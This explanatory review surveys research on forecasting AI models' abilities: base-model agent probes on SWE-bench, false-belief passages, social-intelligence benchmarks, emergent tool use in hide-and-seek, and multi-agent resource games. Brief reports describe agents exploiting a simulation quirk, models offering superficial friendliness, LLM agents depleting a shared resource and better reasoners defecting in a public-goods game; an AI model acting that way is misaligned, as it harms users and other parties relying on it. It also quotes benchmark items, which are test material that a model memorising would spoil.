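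The short-program tests may also have predicted poorly because the models' scores were bunched together. The ten base models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, but their post-trained versions ranged from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval had the largest weight of any benchmark in Ruan and colleagues' formulas for predicting the agent scores of 2023 chat models, so a test can lose its predictive value within a few years.

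### How much ten models can show

Ten models are too few to establish which test is best. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench and 0.85 to 0.99 for Decisive-Action BPB. Even HumanEval's interval, about −0.8 to 0.3, includes positive values. Yu and colleagues report no intervals and treat their correlations only as indicative.

The difference between very high correlations is also smaller than it looks. With ten models, one swap between neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.988, and three separate swaps give 0.964. Three of the post-trained models scored 69.2, 70.7 and 71.3%, and the companies used different training methods and scaffolds, so getting those three in the right order takes some luck.

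To remove differences in post-training, the researchers fine-tuned three of the base models on the same data. The resulting ranking of the models matched the published one. All three probes also gave this ranking when the trajectories came from SWE-Pro, another benchmark, but two of them swapped a pair of models with DeepSWE trajectories. A random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

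Decisive-Action BPB may rank models by their familiarity with competent code in general rather than their knowledge of which repair works. The researchers also used BPB to answer the Patch MCQ questions by selecting the option with the lowest value. On the DeepSWE questions, the ten models were right 26 to 28% of the time with this method, compared with 25% for guessing. The golden action was hardly more probable under the models than edits that fail. Familiarity with competent code could still be a good predictor of their later performance.

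All three probes also depend on trajectories from finished frontier agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3). Those agents have already found the relevant file and ruled out some mistakes before the base model is tested, so a model that is good at finishing repairs but poor at finding faults would look better than it is. Models whose training text includes work by similar agents might also have an advantage. Nobody can build the probes for a task until some agent has solved it, so the probes can help a developer catch up with existing agents but can't show when an ability will first appear.

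### Running a base model as an agent

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called ASAP to let base models do whole tasks. Several of these researchers had also worked on APTBench. They changed the scaffold so that an agent's work looks like a document to continue, with free text for its reasoning and simple tags around each command and result. The first three steps come from a finished agent and show the base model how to continue the document without revealing the solution. If the model tries to submit its work before editing anything, or repeats the same command, it gets one hint for each of these mistakes.

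The format strongly affects the score. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters solved 4% when the whole record was in JSON, a strict format for structured data, and 33% in the new format. Without the three opening steps, it still solved 24%. A near-zero score can therefore reflect the interface much more than the model's ability.

The choice of scaffold still affected scores after these changes. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters solved 22% of SWE-bench Verified in an adapted version of one standard scaffold, SWE-agent, and 33% in another, OpenHands. Six models ranked similarly in the two scaffolds, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. A developer can thus use ASAP to separate strong base models from weak ones, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scaffold was used.

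The researchers also followed one of their own models, which has 30 billion parameters, through five phases of pretraining. Context length is how much text, in tokens, the model learns to process at once.

| Stage | Main change in training | Context length | Tasks solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | 8,000 | – |
| 2 | Better text, including questions and instructions | 8,000 | 10.15% |
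| 3 | Agent trajectories added | 32,000 | 27.30% |
| 4 | Longer context | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| 5 | Longer context | 256,000 | 30.65% |

In stage 2, the model mainly learned the format. The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, but at the end of the stage only 36% of attempts produced a change that could be applied to the code, and 10.15% solved the task. In stage 3, the share of attempts that produced such a change rose to 64%, and the model ran tests in 66% of its attempts. It also got stuck in repetitive loops less often.

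### Two changes at once

Stage 3 introduced agent trajectories and a longer context together, so either could have caused the jump that seems to mark when the model became an agent. The trajectories may have taught the model to edit and test code, or it may already have had those skills but been unable to use them in a long task. The record of commands and results can exceed 8,000 tokens after a few steps, and the stage 2 model could process a record that long only with a technique that extends its context beyond the length used in training.

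The later stages don't show whether the trajectories or the longer context caused the improvement. Further increases in context length added only 2.65 and 0.70 points, but that could be because 32,000 tokens are already enough for most tasks. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to train one copy of the stage 2 model on trajectories with the short context, and another on ordinary text with the longer one. If only the first copy improved, the trajectories would be the cause. If neither did, the model might need both.

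The developers planned the five stages as training phases, so a jump that coincides with a change of phase does not meet van der Maas and Molenaar's standard for a stage of ability. The order in which skills appear may also depend on the plan, as it can when models learn skills from different mixtures of text. The model learned to write valid tool calls before it learned to repair software, but its developers had trained it on instructions before trajectories. If they had included trajectories from the start, both skills might have improved together. Part of the order is fixed, and Brainerd would call it a measurement sequence, because an agent in this scaffold can't edit a file without a valid command.

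The study does provide good evidence that agent performance can improve while scores on conventional tests barely change. During the last third of stage 3, the share of solved tasks rose by 4.35 points, but the model's average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09. A developer who tracked only that average would have missed much of the improvement in stage 3. In the last third of stage 2, the conventional average rose by 2.31 points and the share of solved tasks by 0.73. With eight attempts at each of 500 tasks, the standard error of a change in the share of solved tasks is at most about one point, so chance can't easily explain the gain in stage 3, though it could explain the gain of 1.10 points in the last third of stage 4.

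### Similar base models, different agents

Two base models with similar ASAP scores performed very differently as agents after post-training. Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, solved 34.23% of SWE-bench Verified before post-training and 49.40% afterwards. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.70% to 74.00%. The gap grew from about 3 percentage points to almost 25.

These gains don't measure the effect of post-training alone, because the base models used ASAP, with its opening steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent scaffold. That scaffold may have suited Qwen3.5 badly, since the post-trained model explicitly submitted its work in only 52% of attempts, compared with 89% for MiMo-V2.5. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the same post-trained Qwen3.5 model, which would make its gain 35 points, almost the same as MiMo-V2.5's 36.

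The base models also failed in different ways. MiMo-V2.5 left the code unchanged in 35% of attempts, often because it kept exploring, but about 58% of the changes it made were correct. Qwen3.5 changed the code more often, and about 44% of its changes were correct. After post-training, MiMo-V2.5 left the code unchanged in fewer than 2% of attempts and Qwen3.5 in 13%.

If the additional changes had been right as often as the earlier ones, this improvement alone would have added about 19 points to MiMo-V2.5's score and 4 to Qwen3.5's. A base model that often makes no change may therefore have more to gain than one that makes the wrong change, although two models are too few to establish this.

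In a fairer comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them all in SWE-agent.

| Base model | Solved before fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 34.23% | 37.47% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 21.85% | 24.60% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 7.38% | 19.60% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 7.12% | 18.70% |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but the two weakest gained about 12 points and the two strongest only about 3. A developer could have predicted the ranking from the base scores, but adding the same number of points to each would have given poor forecasts. Qin and colleagues describe this experiment only as a consistency check and do not claim that ASAP fully predicts performance after post-training.

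### Agent data during pretraining

Developers can also change a base model's potential before post-training begins. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion tokens of agent-focused data, a method they call agentic continual pretraining. They used a context length of 32,000 tokens for the first 200 billion tokens and 128,000 for the rest.

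Recording complete trajectories on that scale would have been too expensive, because every search and web page costs money. Instead, the researchers had language models write questions from collected facts and plan only the first step towards an answer. They also reused old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step they added alternative actions the agent could have taken, followed by the action it actually took and the result. This was meant to teach the model to make decisions rather than memorise one sequence of actions.

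They then fine-tuned the original base model and the new one on the same data, and repeated the comparison with three different datasets. BrowseComp tests how well models search the web for facts that are hard to find, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp (English) | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
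| B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

The new base model did better in every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. The smallest gain on the 103-question subset of GAIA was a single question. The researchers didn't compare the new model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary text, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the agent data. Long contexts and agent data were also introduced together, as in stage 3 of the ASAP study.

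A measurement of a base model's potential as an agent can go out of date before post-training starts. If two developers begin with the same checkpoint and only one adds agent data, they will end up with different agents despite the same early score.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Whether a coverage test can set a limit on later performance depends on what post-training does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues, as summarised by Yu and colleagues, concluded that this mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has.

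They compare models' success rates with one attempt and with many. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. Given 100 attempts, the base model still has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If both models solve the same problems when given enough attempts, training has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could even make a model lose more rare solutions than it gained.

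The training method is one reason to expect this. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's use of a tool for mathematical puzzles from less than one call per attempt to about one, and the model solved more puzzles. But puzzles on which all 16 sampled attempts had failed remained difficult, because there was no successful attempt to reinforce.

Some changes in agents also look like sharpening. The two base models in the ASAP comparison revised their code sensibly after a failed test in 32% and 28% of cases, and their post-trained versions did so about twice as often. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning taught an agent to use specialised tools in place of some general shell commands, which fell from 23% to 14% of its tool calls. The agent also got better at checking its own work and recovering from errors, although recovery remained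 its weakest skill.

Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning expanded the range of tasks a model could solve, rather than just sharpening existing abilities, when the tasks required several uses of a tool. Zhai varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt. The advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning grew with more attempts instead of disappearing. Fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of tasks the model could solve, so Zhai attributed the gain from reinforcement learning to the model's own exploration rather than its exposure to the data.

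These findings may be compatible, because a model can have some ability at every step of a long task and still almost never complete it. For example, if a task requires five decisions and a base model gets each right 10% of the time, independently, it will succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts. Even 1,000 attempts give it only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If training on easier tasks raises the probability for each decision to 70%, the model will solve the task in 17% of single attempts. The complete solution would then seem new in any practical number of attempts, although the base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time.

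On this account, coverage of whole tasks would underestimate what a base model could become, and coverage of single decisions would be a better guide. The probes of Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring single decisions because they supply the earlier steps, but they test only the last decision. A model could do well on that one and still fail at an earlier one, such as recognising which file contains the fault.

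## Social reasoning: false beliefs and social skill

Researchers have borrowed tests from child psychology to check whether a model has understood a person, because there is no check as simple as running tests on an agent's software repair. The best known of these is the false-belief task, which measures whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. Psychologists use it to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and feel.

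In children, success on the task depends strongly on age. In a version Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, a mother moves her son's chocolate while he is out, and the child being tested has to say where he will look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn's *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026).

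### One passage and its score

Several recent studies of language models use 192 passages that Trott and colleagues published in 2023. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve it. The text ends at "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage", because David doesn't know that Marta moved the wine.

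A base model can take this test, since it only has to continue the text. Researchers compare the probabilities that it gives to the two locations:

log-odds = log₂(p(original location) / p(new location)).

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.12 and "fridge" a probability of 0.03, the log-odds are log₂ 4 = 2, and a positive number counts as correct. In the true-belief version of the story, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right continuation is "fridge" and the log-odds should be zero or less.

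Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions. The versions differ in what David sees. They also differ in which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't pass by always naming the most recent one. The final sentence varies too, and in some versions it is "David goes to get the wine from the", which avoids the word "thinks".

A model that always chose the original location would get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong. Its total score would be 50%, the same as from guessing. A high false-belief score therefore means little without the true-belief score.

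### Where the task comes in childhood

In 2004, the psychologists Wellman and Liu arranged several theory-of-mind tasks in the order in which young children usually pass them. Children first understand that two people can want different things, and then that two people can believe different things. Next, they realise that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what it contains. After that they pass a false-belief task, and later still they understand that people can hide what they feel. The tasks roughly form a Guttman scale, so a child who passes a later one has usually passed the earlier ones.

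The checkpoint studies of language models cover much less of this sequence. They mostly test reasoning about false beliefs and compare it with grammar or with understanding of the plain facts of a story.

### False beliefs during pretraining

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the 192 passages to checkpoints from two model families. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and had been trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens. The Pythia models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

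Every Pythia model stayed close to chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models rose above chance, late in the main phase of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and a large volume of training text. Comparing the two families can't establish this alone, because their training text differs in content as well as amount. But the 13-billion-parameter model, whose size stayed fixed throughout training, improved only after training on a lot of text.

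Kouwenhoven and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, comparing its progress on false beliefs with its progress on grammar. The model scored over 80% on BLiMP, the test of paired sentences, after 0.05% of its training tokens. It needed 12.5% of the tokens to score above chance on the false-belief task. The researchers describe this as about 25 times longer, but the percentages imply 250 times. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens, it would reach these scores after 2.5 billion and 625 billion tokens. Pythia's training ended well before 625 billion tokens, which is consistent with its failure on the false-belief task.

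Grammar therefore develops long before false-belief performance, but this order is little help in forecasting. BLiMP scores stayed stable for the rest of training, while false-belief scores fluctuated. A developer watching the grammar score would see almost no change for hundreds of billions of tokens before the false-belief score moved.

### Keeping track of the scene

Situation modelling, or keeping track of the basic facts of a story, is a closer candidate for a prerequisite. Rivière and colleagues tested it by adding four questions to each passage, which made 768 new items. They asked where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location, and who moved it to the second.

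In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy generally rose earlier and reached a higher level on both location questions and the question of who moved the object than on false-belief questions. A stage account predicts this order, but we would also expect it if false-belief questions were simply harder. The passage states where the wine is, whereas answering a false-belief question requires combining the wine's location with what David saw.

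On the remaining question, who had put the wine in the garage, the model tended to favour Marta throughout pretraining, although David had put it there. Rivière and colleagues argue that the false-belief task should, in principle, depend on knowing which character put the object in each place. If so, the model could do the whole task without being able to do one of its parts, as in some of Liu and colleagues' composite tasks. The question's wording probably doesn't explain this, because the bias remained at the final checkpoint when the researchers used the same verb for both characters.

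But this fact isn't obviously a prerequisite, because David would still expect the wine to be in the garage if he had watched someone else put it there. His belief depends on whether he saw Marta move it, and none of the four questions tests that. In Wellman and Liu's sequence, the step immediately before false belief is judging who knows what. Testing checkpoints on that ability would give better evidence for or against a stage account than asking who stored the wine.

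Rivière and colleagues also replaced David with Marta in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the fully pretrained 13-billion-parameter model tended to wrongly favour the garage, and it was more likely to do so in stories where David had a false belief. The model seems to have learned that somebody in such a story is mistaken without reliably keeping track of who.

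### The effect of "thinks"

The verb "thinks" also has a large effect on the standard passages. The table below gives Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 models at the end of the main phase of pretraining. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on 48 passages.

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
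|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The 13-billion-parameter model had its highest false-belief score in the version with "thinks", but that was also where its answers depended least on what David knew. It chose the original location in 81% of the true-belief passages with "thinks", where David had watched the move, only 13 percentage points less often than in the false-belief passages. With "goes to get", it chose the original location in 54% of false-belief passages and 10% of true-belief ones, a difference of 44 points. A developer who looked only at the false-belief passages with "thinks" would miss this and conclude that the model had nearly mastered the task.

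Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, both in OLMo 2 and across the 17 models from six families that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested. Size still helped on balance in OLMo 2, where the average of the four columns rises from 52% for the smallest model to 57%, 64% and 73% for the larger ones.

The same bias makes the apparent jumps during training harder to interpret. Late in pretraining, Rivière and colleagues saw the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy drop suddenly on true-belief passages with "thinks", which should be easy because David knows everything the reader knows. At the same points in training, its accuracy rose on false-belief passages without "thinks".

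A general shift towards the original location could produce both changes. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing that location are −0.4 on a false-belief passage and −0.6 on a true-belief one, so it gets only the second right. If training adds 1 to both, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the model gets only the first right. The gap is still 0.2, so the model is no better at distinguishing what David saw. The measured log-odds also shifted suddenly, so the cut-off at zero is not the only reason for the jumps. Van der Maas and Molenaar counted unstable answers as a sign of a transition between stages, but a transition would not explain why the true-belief score was still only 19% at the end of pretraining.

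The effect has a good linguistic explanation. People tend to say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" when they are sure Bo went, and "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure or know that he didn't. A model trained on such sentences could learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistake.

To test whether this causes the errors, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model on passages with and without "thinks". They averaged the difference over 11 of the stories, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on the twelfth. Adding it to false-belief passages without "thinks" raised accuracy, and subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" also raised accuracy. The answers changed mostly as the researchers expected, which is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than the correlation.

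### The same passages in 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages to 41 fully trained open-weight models. What the character had seen reliably affected the log-odds of 14 models, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% across all 41. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage.

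These totals can also show how much the character's knowledge affects the answers. With equal numbers of true- and false-belief passages, the percentage of original-location answers differs between the two types by twice the accuracy percentage, minus 100. The difference is about 49 percentage points for the best models and 65 for people.

People were also more likely to choose the original location after "thinks", by an amount near the middle of the models' range. The bias therefore doesn't prove that models solve the task in an inhuman way. The larger difference is that models respond more weakly than people to what the character saw.

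Size was the only significant predictor of accuracy, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 percentage points. But size, amount of training text and instruction tuning together explained less than half of the variation between models. The ranking of individual models also differed between studies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters was much more accurate than the 13-billion-parameter version, but Trott and colleagues found that the smaller model did best. The two groups probably used different checkpoints, and they calculated word probabilities in different ways.

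### Post-training and reasoning models

Rivière and colleagues found that post-training helped the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model mainly on false-belief passages that don't use the word "thinks", which are the hardest for most models. Accuracy hardly changed on passages that do use it. One might expect a more general improvement in social reasoning, because post-training rewards a model for understanding what users want.

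Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base models, chat models and reasoning models, which are trained further to reason step by step. Chat models did better than base models overall and were somewhat less affected by the choice of verb. Reasoning models were more affected by it. They improved on false-belief passages with "thinks" but did worse on false-belief passages without it and on true-belief passages.

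The researchers measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning at length makes a model worse at understanding people. It would be fairer to let the models reason first and then score their final answers. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the loss on false-belief passages without "thinks" runs from −0.24 to −1.93 on the log-odds scale, a range from a slight effect to a very large one.

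### What passing the test means

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model has a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that many of them are answering different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation.

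They compare this with multiplication. A lookup table can give the right product for every pair of numbers it contains without multiplying. It would pass a test that checks only whether the answers match, but fail one that checks how it gets them.

This explains part of the disagreement. Studies that report success usually compare the model's answers with people's. Hu and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, and others in which it matched or exceeded adults. Studies that report failure often change a small detail of a familiar story, such as what an object is made of, and find that the model gets it wrong. The researchers conclude that the model must have used a shortcut.

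Both methods have problems. Developers may train a model on published test items, which raises the score without changing how the model reasons about people. An altered story may require more general reasoning than the original, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

The 2026 studies answer some of these objections. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data and did not find the 192 passages, so the models can't have memorised them, though they may have learned the general pattern from similar stories. Rivière and colleagues propose studying how an ability develops as a further check on validity. If a model passed false-belief tests before it could follow the story, that would suggest it was using a shortcut. Their own results are mixed by this standard, since the model learned to answer most of the scene questions first but confused the characters.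 Kouwenhoven and colleagues caution that the effect of "thinks" doesn't rule out genuine reasoning about beliefs, because a learned association could interfere with that reasoning.

How a model arrives at its answers may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict behaviour in situations that resemble the test, but it matters a great deal when the situations differ. A model that has learned to treat absent characters as mistaken will do well on stories like David's and badly with a colleague who missed a meeting but has read the minutes.

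### Exam scores and social judgement

A developer could try to predict social skill from general ability instead of from false-belief tests. In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on 13 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. They wrote a social test called SESI, with 100 multiple-choice questions on each of five abilities, such as empathy and influencing others.

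The questions came from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. In one, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying in the apartment for over a month and goes through the poster's belongings. The question asks how to deal with him, and the correct answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and consider a lock for the bedroom. One wrong option reasonably describes how the poster probably feels, but that answers a different question.

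Xu and colleagues report that SESI correlated less with academic tests than those tests did with each other, and conclude that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence. For 12 of the models, their published scores give a correlation of 0.53 between SESI and the MMLU exam questions, and 0.91 between MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

With so few models, the 95% interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.85. That correlation also depends heavily on one early model, davinci, which scored 0.4% on SESI. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so davinci must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Without davinci, the correlation rises to about 0.65. The rank correlation for all 12 models is 0.61, close to the average of 0.64 that Kearns found between different reasoning tasks. By that comparison, SESI is about as closely related to MMLU as reasoning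 tests typically are to each other.

A restricted range of ability can't explain the weaker correlation, because the MMLU scores ran from 25 to 81%. Chance variation in the choice of questions can't explain much of it either. With 500 questions, it would typically move a score by about 2 percentage points, while the scores other than davinci's had a standard deviation of nearly 8.

A more serious problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote the correct answers, by summarising the five most popular replies to each post, and some of the wrong ones. It then scored highest on the test, at 55.2%, just ahead of GPT-4, which beat it by 14 points on MMLU. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage in recognising its own phrasing. People could also reasonably disagree with some of the answers, as with the empathy questions in CogLM.

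The models' most common error was what Xu and colleagues call superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. When the researchers told six models to be disagreeable rather than agreeable, all six scored 3 to 6 points higher. Exam scores are unlikely to predict this kind of error, which the researchers suspect comes from post-training that rewards general helpfulness and harmlessness.

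### Social skill in SocialArena

Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 newer models write the next turn in a conversation. In one scenario, Alex, who has founded a successful company, meets his former colleague Jamie, whose department is losing staff. The model, playing Alex, first describes what the characters may be thinking and feeling, then writes what Alex says and does.

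At least three trained annotators compared each pair of responses. The researchers collected 17,676 votes on 5,702 scenarios and used them to calculate Elo ratings. The three highest-rated models were GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8, all released between November 2025 and January 2026.

Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving. They point to models such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which perform similarly on science, programming and agent benchmarks but differ widely in SocialArena. A few such pairs show that general ability doesn't determine social skill, but not that the two are unrelated. The leaderboard suggests a link, since closed models from large developers took the top places and three small models, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, were at the bottom. Measuring the link would require correlating the ratings with general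 scores across all 15 models.

Even then, a restricted range could make the correlation look weaker than it is. If two abilities have a correlation of r among all models, and a study includes only models whose general ability varies u times as much, the expected correlation falls to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, the correlation in the study would be only 0.55. Fifteen recent models probably vary less in general ability than the models Xu and colleagues tested, which ranged from the original davinci to GPT-4. A weak correlation among the fifteen would therefore be compatible with a strong one among models in general.

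Disagreement between annotators adds noise. All three chose the same one of four verdicts in 39% of cases and three different verdicts in 8%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had guessed. But each model took part in at least 700 comparisons, so the errors largely average out in the overall ranking, and noise probably isn't the main reason for the differences between similarly capable models.

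The ranking of models changes with the type of scenario, and noise can't easily explain this either. Wang and colleagues split the comparisons for each type in half and ranked the models separately on each half. The two rankings agreed well for families, friendships, romantic relationships and several other types, but rankings for different types agreed much less. A model that handles a quarrel between friends well may therefore be a poor choice for a conversation with a manager. No single score, whether from an exam or a false-belief test, could predict the ranking in both situations.

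The annotators' comments also suggest that models are worse at acting on a social situation than at understanding it. Six of the ten most common themes concerned behaviour, such as failing to calm a conflict, and most comments on these themes were negative. The comments don't cleanly separate behaviour from understanding, because annotators had instructions to prefer a correct analysis of someone's mind only if it led to better behaviour. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 similarly could track characters' beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions based on them.

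SocialArena has its own limits as a measure of skill in use. Each model writes a single response, so the annotators can't see whether a relationship improves over several exchanges. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the characters are fictional. Replacing the annotators with language models would make longer tests affordable, but the four models Wang and colleagues tried as judges matched the experts' verdict in only 43 to 45% of cases, compared with 84% for a human annotator.

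### Whether false-belief scores predict social skill

Even for people, evidence that false-belief performance predicts social skill is disputed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research linking it to abilities such as detecting lies and avoiding tactless remarks. Rivière and colleagues cite other work in which false-belief performance predicted little and agreed poorly with related tests.

None of these studies gave the same language models both the false-belief passages and a test of social skill in conversation. The gap between understanding and acting gives some reason to expect results on the two to be only weakly related. For example, a model can know that David is wrong about the wine and still correct him in a way that embarrasses him in front of his guests.

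This is also hard to test on closed models, because the log-odds score requires the probabilities of particular words, which developers usually don't release. Researchers could start with open models of similar size, measure how much the models' answers depend on what the character knows, and have people rate the models' conversations. The false-belief score isn't enough by itself, because a model that assumes everyone is wrong would score highly.

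## Groups of agents: whether individual ability predicts collective behaviour

False-belief passages and tests of social judgement assess one model at a time. Developers also run agents in groups, where the result depends on how capable each agent is and on how the agents divide work and share information. The best evidence that a group's behaviour develops in stages, including stages of tool use, comes from an experiment whose agents were not language models.

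### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. Hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, while seekers scored the opposite. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

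The two teams went through six strategies:

1. Seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers moved ramps up to the forts and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders began to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
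5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the fort, which a quirk of the simulation allowed.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Much of this order follows from the game, and an agent's stage depends partly on its opponents. Hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until seekers start using them. Hiders could already move and lock boxes in the second stage, so the fourth stage may have required a new reason to lock things more than a new ability.

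The number of stages the agents reach also depends on their environment. In a version without walls, the agents reached only four stages, and with one player on each side they reached only two. A developer who had studied only that simplest version would have seen no sign of the later strategies.

### Whether the skills transferred

Baker and colleagues then trained the agents further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that had no earlier training and with agents that had been trained to explore by being rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

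| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn |
| Count boxes that have disappeared behind a wall | Slightly worse than exploring agents |

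Experience of the game did not help the agents build a shelter, even though this is the task most like building a fort. The researchers suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about representing their surroundings, but that their skills were too closely tied to the game to use elsewhere.

They also repeated the tests with agents from each of the six stages, which shows more directly whether a stage predicts ability. Scores for returning to the starting point rose from stage to stage and were 20% higher in the sixth than in the first. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet begun to use tools, did about as well as those from later stages.

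Agents showed a third pattern when counting hidden boxes. First-stage agents did extremely well, but agents from later stages had lost the ability. The task requires keeping track of hidden objects, which all of Piaget's later stages depend on, yet these agents went on to more complex strategies without it. The loss may be less complete than it looks. The researchers froze the network for this test and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory, so the information could still have been there in a form that was harder to read.

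### Sharing a limited resource

Researchers usually study groups of language models by putting several copies of the same model together and comparing the results across models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource. Each run has five agents (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025), and they succeed if they keep harvesting without using up the resource.

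Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to a limit of 100. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow back to only 50, and taking 15 each again the next month empties the lake.

An agent that can work this out has good reason to hold back, so more capable models should do better in this game. Only the largest and most powerful models sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Piatti and colleagues also found that communication between the agents was key to success, so the result did not depend on the model alone.

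### How a better reasoner can lower the group's return

In other games, an agent does better for itself by letting the group down. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public-goods game. Each of N agents receives e tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by α and divides it equally, so an agent that contributes c tokens receives

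payoff = (e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N.

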